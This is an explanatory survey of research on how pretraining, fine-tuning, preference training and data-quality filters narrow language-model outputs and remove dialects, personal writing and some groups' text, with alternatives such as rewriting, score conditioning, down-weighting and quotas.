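Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the sameness of model outputs comes mostly from pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 950 LIMA examples plus 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects, then asked it for 100 metaphors about each of five topics. For four of the topics, the model clearly favoured certain comparisons, such as time to a river, although none of these was in the fine-tuning data.

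Fortier and colleagues next added one metaphor per topic. The model's existing favourite then appeared in 48 to 92% of the answers, compared with 1 to 12% for its sixth most common metaphor. The model did not learn food metaphors such as "time is a sandwich" from a single example, but it did from five to seven copies of the same one. The repeated copies show that fine-tuning data can introduce convergence, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify it. Introducing a new habit does take more examples than strengthening an old one. In a forum pool, common phrases the model already favours therefore need very little repetition to dominate its answers.

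### What preference training adds

Assistants usually go through preference training after supervised fine-tuning, and it narrows outputs for a different reason. In the standard form that Skobelev and colleagues set out, the ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the model before this stage, r is the reward for response y, and β controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one. If a model gives two answers equally often, one earns 1 more unit of reward and β is 0.5, the odds become e², or 7.4 to 1. The model now gives the preferred answer 88% of the time, and the effective number of answers falls from 2 to 1.27. More preference data doesn't help, because this is the goal of the training. Supervised fine-tuning has the data's own variety as its goal.

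In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured output diversity separately at each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The Think model was fine-tuned on 2.3 million solutions by two teacher models. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained on 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several GPT models. Both then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

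| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think model had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity before preference training began, so preference training can't be the only cause of the loss. Fortier and colleagues found the same pattern in larger Olmo and Tülu models, whose answers to open-ended questions were already close paraphrases of each other after supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the narrow choice of teachers, and the Instruct model's partial recovery is consistent with that. But the two datasets also differ in their tasks and format, so the number of teachers is only one possible cause. The finished Instruct model was no more diverse despite its broader data, because DPO removed much of the diversity that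 the data had preserved.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of data selection. That would require fine-tuning one model on a high-scoring subset and another on a random subset of the same size, then comparing how varied their answers are before any preference training.

Some of the lost diversity was variety among wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers only. On a test of checkable instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a narrowing in the range of correct answers. In mathematics, 57 to 64% remained, and on one set of programming problems, less than 10% did.

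Stories have no wrong answers to remove. For a typical writing prompt, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, while the finished models' 16 amounted to about 2.6. An LLM judge still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time, because it compared one pair of stories at a time and so couldn't take into account how much each model repeated itself.

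## Whose writing a filter removes, and how to keep it

A filter can also narrow a dataset by removing some people's writing more often than others'. Most studies of this problem examine pretraining, where developers filter a huge web crawl down to a usable size. Their results may not carry over to fine-tuning, which uses far less text and teaches a model how to answer.

### Reddit's upvotes and GPT-3's filter

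To train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) point out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that the voters were a narrow group. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

OpenAI never released this collection, so Gururangan and colleagues examined OpenWebText, an open replica. One percent of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents. The ten largest contributors, mostly British and American news sites, supplied about 11%. The study has no matching figure for unfiltered web pages, so part of this concentration may come from the web itself rather than the upvote rule.

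Reddit votes also influenced which pages GPT-3 was trained on. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish reference texts (the Reddit-selected pages, Wikipedia and books) from random Common Crawl pages, and favored pages that resembled the references. A page's chance of being included therefore depended partly on how closely it resembled what Reddit users had shared, even if its writer had never used Reddit.

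### The school newspaper audit

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from 240 million words each of reference text and Common Crawl. On new text, it told the two apart 91.7% of the time. They then scored 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019. Each score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an article is "high quality". School newspapers are useful for this because they share a genre and census data can describe the area around each school.

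The first analysis covered 10,000 opinion pieces. The table shows how much each feature changed the score with the others held constant. The topic effects are relative to articles about food.

| Feature | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| About Trump and the presidential election | +34.6 |
| About sports | +24.6 |
| About music | +11.3 |
| About school and college | −3.7 |
| Contains "I", "you" or similar pronouns | −5.4 |
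| Twice as long | +8.8 |

The second analysis compared the average scores of 968 schools. Larger schools scored higher, as did those in urban, wealthy and well-educated areas. Each effect was modest, but several can apply to the same school. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county and another is in an entirely rural one. In the first school's area, 60% of adults have degrees, compared with 20% in the second's, and homes cost four times as much. The first school also has four times as many students. The regression predicts that its articles will score 12.5 points higher on average: 6.9 points from the urban-rural difference, 2.4 from education, 2.0 from home prices and 1.2 from school size. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

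Perhaps the articles from wealthier areas were simply better. Nobody rated them, so the study can't rule this out, but the classifier's scores had little to do with three other measures of quality:

- **Accuracy.** Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources had similar scores, with no statistically significant difference.
- **Exam marks.** Scores for 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The exam question mattered far more. Essays about advertising scored very high, while essays about group travel, which often drew on personal experience, scored near the bottom.
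- **Literary prizes.** Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize tended to score lower than fan fiction.

Gururangan and colleagues state several limits. Their sample includes only schools that used one website template and kept an archive, so it probably misses the poorest and richest schools. Postcodes are a rough guide to a school's pupils, and the results may not hold for other kinds of text, such as social media. The study also measured only scores and did not train a model on the filtered text, so it can't show what the lost articles would have contributed.

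### Newer quality filters

Many current filters predict the score a language model would give a page for educational value. The best-known one produced FineWeb-Edu, which according to *GneissWeb* (2025) kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A looser threshold kept 36%. The score can depend on style as well as content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to pass the filter. The grading prompt in *TBDFiltering* (2026) explicitly rewards style, basing 40% of the grade on linguistic quality and counting frequent spelling and grammar errors as a sign of low quality.

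Pages with user comments rarely survive filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether planted comments would reach a model by running such pages through the filters for Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. The first set of rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder. Only 5.5% passed all three. Some of the loss was intentional, since a developer of an English model has no use for pages in other languages.

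### Dialects and smaller languages

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on web pages in White Mainstream English and in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar. Thirteen were more likely to remove the AAL pages. Of the corpora in the study, FineWeb-Edu had the smallest share of AAL documents (0.0009%), and the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 had the largest (0.18%).

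Their counts for C4 show how much a crude filter can remove. C4's creators discarded every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. By these counts, the list removed about 37% of AAL documents but only about 8% of documents overall.

The figures depend on a classifier that often mistakes other text for AAL. Three AAL speakers checked a sample of the documents it had picked from C4. They found features of AAL in 45% of the documents that the classifier had rated 50 to 60% likely to be AAL, but in only 23% of those it had rated over 90% likely. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The test of the 16 filters used pages rated at least 80% likely, so perhaps fewer than a third of them contained any AAL. The filters may still discriminate against AAL, but the result of 13 out of 16 is weaker evidence of this than it appears.

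Adding more text that resembles AAL wouldn't necessarily help either. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features probably weren't written by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements.

A filtered corpus for a smaller language can leave out whole varieties of that language. The Somali corpus in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) covers only the standard language. It has no conversational text and no text in Maay Maay, which many people in southern Somalia speak. A classifier can also have high accuracy and still miss every high-quality page, as two of the three Arabic classifiers did in one test in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025). This is possible when almost every page in the test is bad, because a classifier that rejects everything is then nearly always right.

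Public fine-tuning datasets also tend to favour American English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched 21 public datasets for fine-tuning and preference training for words that differ between American and British English. All 21 favoured American forms, which made up 76% of the 28.9 million matches. The share ranged from 65% in Dolly to 90% in a version of WizardLM, which is model-written. The study didn't examine how the datasets were filtered, so it can't show how much of the imbalance comes from selection. But a method that takes most of its subset from WizardLM, as DS2 did, could easily increase the imbalance.

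### Toxicity filters

Toxicity filters often remove text because of the people it mentions. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four such filters and three guardrails (models that screen an assistant's inputs and outputs). The word list used for C4 flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

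These rates look high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They show which filter tends to catch sentences about each group, not how often the filters remove such sentences from the web as a whole. A second word list, of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often. All three guardrails flagged sentences about women and transgender people more often, so the evidence against them is more consistent.

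Two linguistics students also reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. They often thought a sentence contained useful information, such as one explaining how doctors examine a wart. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so 88.5% is probably not the error rate for flagged text in general. The students agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions.

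### Reddit's AI search

In an audit titled *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) found a similar preference for formal writing in Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit and summarizes the comments it finds. The study concerns retrieval rather than training, since the system chooses comments to show readers and no model learns from the selection. The researchers submitted each of 10,000 questions based on real posts three times, and compared the chosen comments with others in the same threads.

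The system mostly chose popular comments. The typical chosen comment had a higher score than 91% of its thread, while the typical rejected comment was near the middle. Formal writing raised the odds of selection by 49% for each standard deviation, and signs of personal experience, such as "I" and the past tense, lowered them by 21%. When Goyal and colleagues compared comments with similar scores, positions and posting times, signs of personal experience still lowered the odds by 14%, so popularity explains only part of the effect.

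People often go to these communities to learn what an illness or a divorce was like for someone else, so removing such comments makes a search tool less useful. It is less clear that an assistant should learn to write them.

### What fine-tuning changes

LIMA's filter deliberately removed first-person answers because an assistant that imitates phrases like "my doctor told me" will invent a doctor. There is also good reason to filter out some kinds of dialect. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, although these users would presumably still want a chatbot to understand African American Language.

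A model can learn to understand dialect, personal stories and unusual spelling in prompts without learning to write that way, as with the typing errors described earlier. A developer should therefore filter prompts much more loosely than responses. A single score for the whole exchange could discard an excellent answer because the user asked the question informally.

Removing a dialect from fine-tuning data probably won't erase what the base model learned about it in pretraining. It could still make the assistant worse at answering people who write in that dialect, but none of these audits tested this.

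### The case for filtering anyway

Raw web text is full of repeated boilerplate, code fragments, pornography and spam, so developers have to select from it. Filtering also usually improves results on standard tests. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) notes that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu beat models trained on unfiltered data on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Filtering can help in other languages too. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), a classifier trained on several languages gave better average accuracy than no filtering in both Chinese and Spanish.

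Filtering may even be the more inclusive choice if the alternative is a list of approved sources. A filtered crawl is biased, but it can still include writers whom no publisher or encyclopedia would. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) relied mainly on strictly filtered and deduplicated web pages, and found that these could do better than the hand-picked books, papers and encyclopedias that developers once thought they needed to train a good model.

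Some of the text that filters remove would also harm the people it seems to represent if it were kept. The AAL speakers in Deas and colleagues' study found inappropriate and stereotyped texts more often in the version of C4 that wasn't filtered with the word list. In the filtered version, they still considered 28.9% of the AAL texts inappropriate for a model to generate.

This is a strong case for some filtering but a weaker one for very strict filtering. Standard benchmarks contain little dialect or personal writing, so they can't measure much of what is lost when a filter removes it. The choice of benchmark also affects which filter looks best. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, whose classifier was trained partly on popular posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. FineWeb-Edu did better on academic tests, and DCLM on two tests of common sense.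 A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on the academic tests, which suggests that combining filters with different biases can recover some variety with little loss on those tests.

Strict filtering may also help less than developers assume. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that DCLM's filters keep only 2.1% of the original tokens, but that pretraining was "surprisingly resilient" to looser filters. Fine-tuning is much less likely to be resilient, because a few thousand bad answers can make up most of the data.

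### Toxic text that a model needs to recognise

A model trained on text without insults may be bad at detecting them, including in its own output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The models became steadily better at detecting toxic text as 4chan's share of the total rose from 0 to 25%.

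They also became more toxic, but easier to correct. The table shows the toxicity of the models' output, from 0 to 100, on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups.

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
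| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering finds a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations the other way while the model writes. This works badly if the model uses almost the same direction for something else. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a vector of length 1 that points in a feature's direction. An entanglement of 0 means that no other feature overlaps with it, and 1 means that another feature lies along the same line. In a toy model with more features than dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the training data included more of it. The researchers suggest that 4chan text does the same for toxicity, so that steering can remove it with less damage to other abilities.

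This explanation is plausible, but the models with 4chan text also trained on more text overall, because the amount of C4 stayed the same. A control with an equal amount of extra harmless forum text would show whether toxicity itself made the difference. The models were also small, and the advantage after supervised fine-tuning was less than 2 points. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan and rose beyond that.

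Other work suggests that the benefit depends on what the developer wants to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical text from pretraining, and the models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as a model trained on everything. When the filter removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, the models were also at least as easy to align on medical questions. The paper suggests that a model can recognise medical text because it is unfamiliar, while toxicity is harder to recognise without examples because toxic and harmless texts share many words.

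In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved models' behaviour more than only filtering out discussion of misbehaving systems. According to the paper, filters are still useful for keeping dangerous technical knowledge or especially harmful examples out of a model.

All these results come from pretraining, where a model learns what kinds of text exist. Fine-tuning teaches it how to respond, so a toxic response is a bad example to train on. The developer can still include abusive messages in the prompts and pair them with good replies.

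### Rewriting and correcting

A developer can have a language model correct a flawed answer instead of discarding it. In the experiment by Chen and Mueller described earlier, correction did better than filtering alone. *FiNE* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines correction and filtering on Chinese data. The official chat version of the model Yi-1.5-9B scored 5.20 on AlignBench, a test of Chinese assistants, while a version fine-tuned on a public dataset scored 4.12. Data from FiNE cut the gap from 1.08 to 0.35. The resulting model also beat the official version by 8.45 points on HalluQA, which tests whether a model makes false statements. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from correction.

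Rewriting takes extra computation, since a model has to process every flawed example. A rewriter can also introduce errors, and it tends to replace the writer's voice with its own. Goyal and colleagues measured this in Reddit Answers, where words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the comments it quoted but 0.06% of the words in its answers. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered the same questions from web searches, they also used these words far less than the commenters did. Light editing should do less damage, since a summary of many comments naturally contains less first-person writing than an edited version of one.

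Quality scores won't show that a rewriter has removed the original voice, and they may even rise, since "educational" filters score Wikipedia-style text higher. A developer who wants to keep that voice could ask the rewriter to change only factual errors, then compare the use of pronouns, dialect and vocabulary before and after.

### Labelling examples with their scores

Another option is to keep every example and tell the model how good each one is. Score-conditioned training adds the score s to the prompt x, so the model learns the probability of a response y given both,

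$$P_\theta(y \mid x, s)$$

and the developer asks for a high score when using the model. Bad examples then teach the model what low-scoring text looks like, and it can still learn facts and vocabulary from them.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tests two versions of this idea in pretraining. One adds a numerical toxicity score to each text, and the other adds a sentence saying whether the text is toxic. Asking for non-toxic text reduced toxicity on ToxiGen from 41.4 to 22.0 with the score and 19.0 with the sentence. On a second set of prompts, the change was much smaller, from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1, respectively. Both models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text.

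There is a worked example of fine-tuning on forum posts, but little evidence. *Trajectory-Conditioned SFT for writing Reddit Posts really well* describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on Reddit posts labelled with their community and number of upvotes. The model's sample outputs for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 upvotes differ, but they don't clearly improve as the requested number rises. The blog post includes no measurements and no comparison with a model trained only on popular posts.

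One danger of this method is that a model can learn an effect of high scores as if it were a cause. When prompted for a 100-upvote post about a headache, the model generated a plea for advice, followed by an "edit" saying that the writer was now in the emergency room and feeling better. Its post about an app launch included thanks to readers for feedback they had never given. People often add such updates after a post becomes popular, so the model learned to include them in high-scoring posts from the start. Conditioning on votes also reproduces the voters' biases, because a high score still reflects whatever the community liked.

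### Down-weighting

The weight p_i of an example in the fine-tuning loss doesn't have to be 0 or 1. A developer who is unsure about an answer could give it a weight of 0.2, which is a fifth of its normal influence. Suppose all the answers in a pool are equally long, and a quarter of them have an unwanted habit. Giving each answer in that quarter a weight of 0.2 reduces their share of the total weight from 25% to 6.25%, just as if a filter had removed four fifths of them.

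Down-weighting doubtful examples, rather than removing them, keeps rare topics and styles in the training set even if the scorer wrongly marks them down. But the model may still learn unwanted habits from those examples, as models can pick up a format from very few examples. It also saves no computation, because the model has to process every example. Keeping each doubtful example with a probability of 0.2 has the same effect on average as giving it a weight of 0.2 and takes less computation, though it may remove the only example of a topic or style.

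None of the audits compares down-weighting with removal, so the case for down-weighting rests mainly on this reasoning. It makes most sense when the scorer is often wrong and the flaws in the text are mild. Dangerous medical answers should still be removed entirely.

### Quotas by topic or group

With a quota, the developer ranks each example only against others of its kind. Suppose a pool has 9,000 answers in standard English and 1,000 in a dialect, and the developer wants to keep 3,000. The scorer gives answers lower scores for being in the dialect.

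| Rule | Standard English kept | Dialect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 3,000 scores overall | 2,950 | 50 |
| Highest 30% of each group | 2,700 | 300 |

The quota replaces 250 answers, about 8% of the subset. If the two groups write equally good answers, this corrects the scorer's bias without lowering quality, but if the scores are right, the replacements are worse. A developer can find out which is true by asking people who know the dialect to compare samples of the answers the quota would add and remove.

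Topic quotas are easier to apply, because embeddings can sort text by subject. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining run that filtered more strictly over time, eventually keeping only the top 35% of documents by educational score. To keep important subjects in the mixture as the amount of data fell, the developers also grouped documents by topic and sampled from groups that matched their target subjects, such as science and technical documentation. This protects topics that a developer already values but does little for people who write about other subjects.

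A quota for a group of writers requires a reliable way to identify the group. If only 30% of the documents that a classifier labels as dialect are dialect, a quota of 300 would contain about 90 correct examples, and the rest might be other text, such as lists of song titles. Recording writers' race, income or location would be more accurate, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that doing so on a large scale would amount to invasive surveillance.

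A quota also can't keep text that the pool doesn't contain. Most of the filters Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep transcripts of natural AAL conversation than tweets or song lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online. For a group that hardly appears in the pool, collecting new text with its members' consent will probably help more than any change to the filter.
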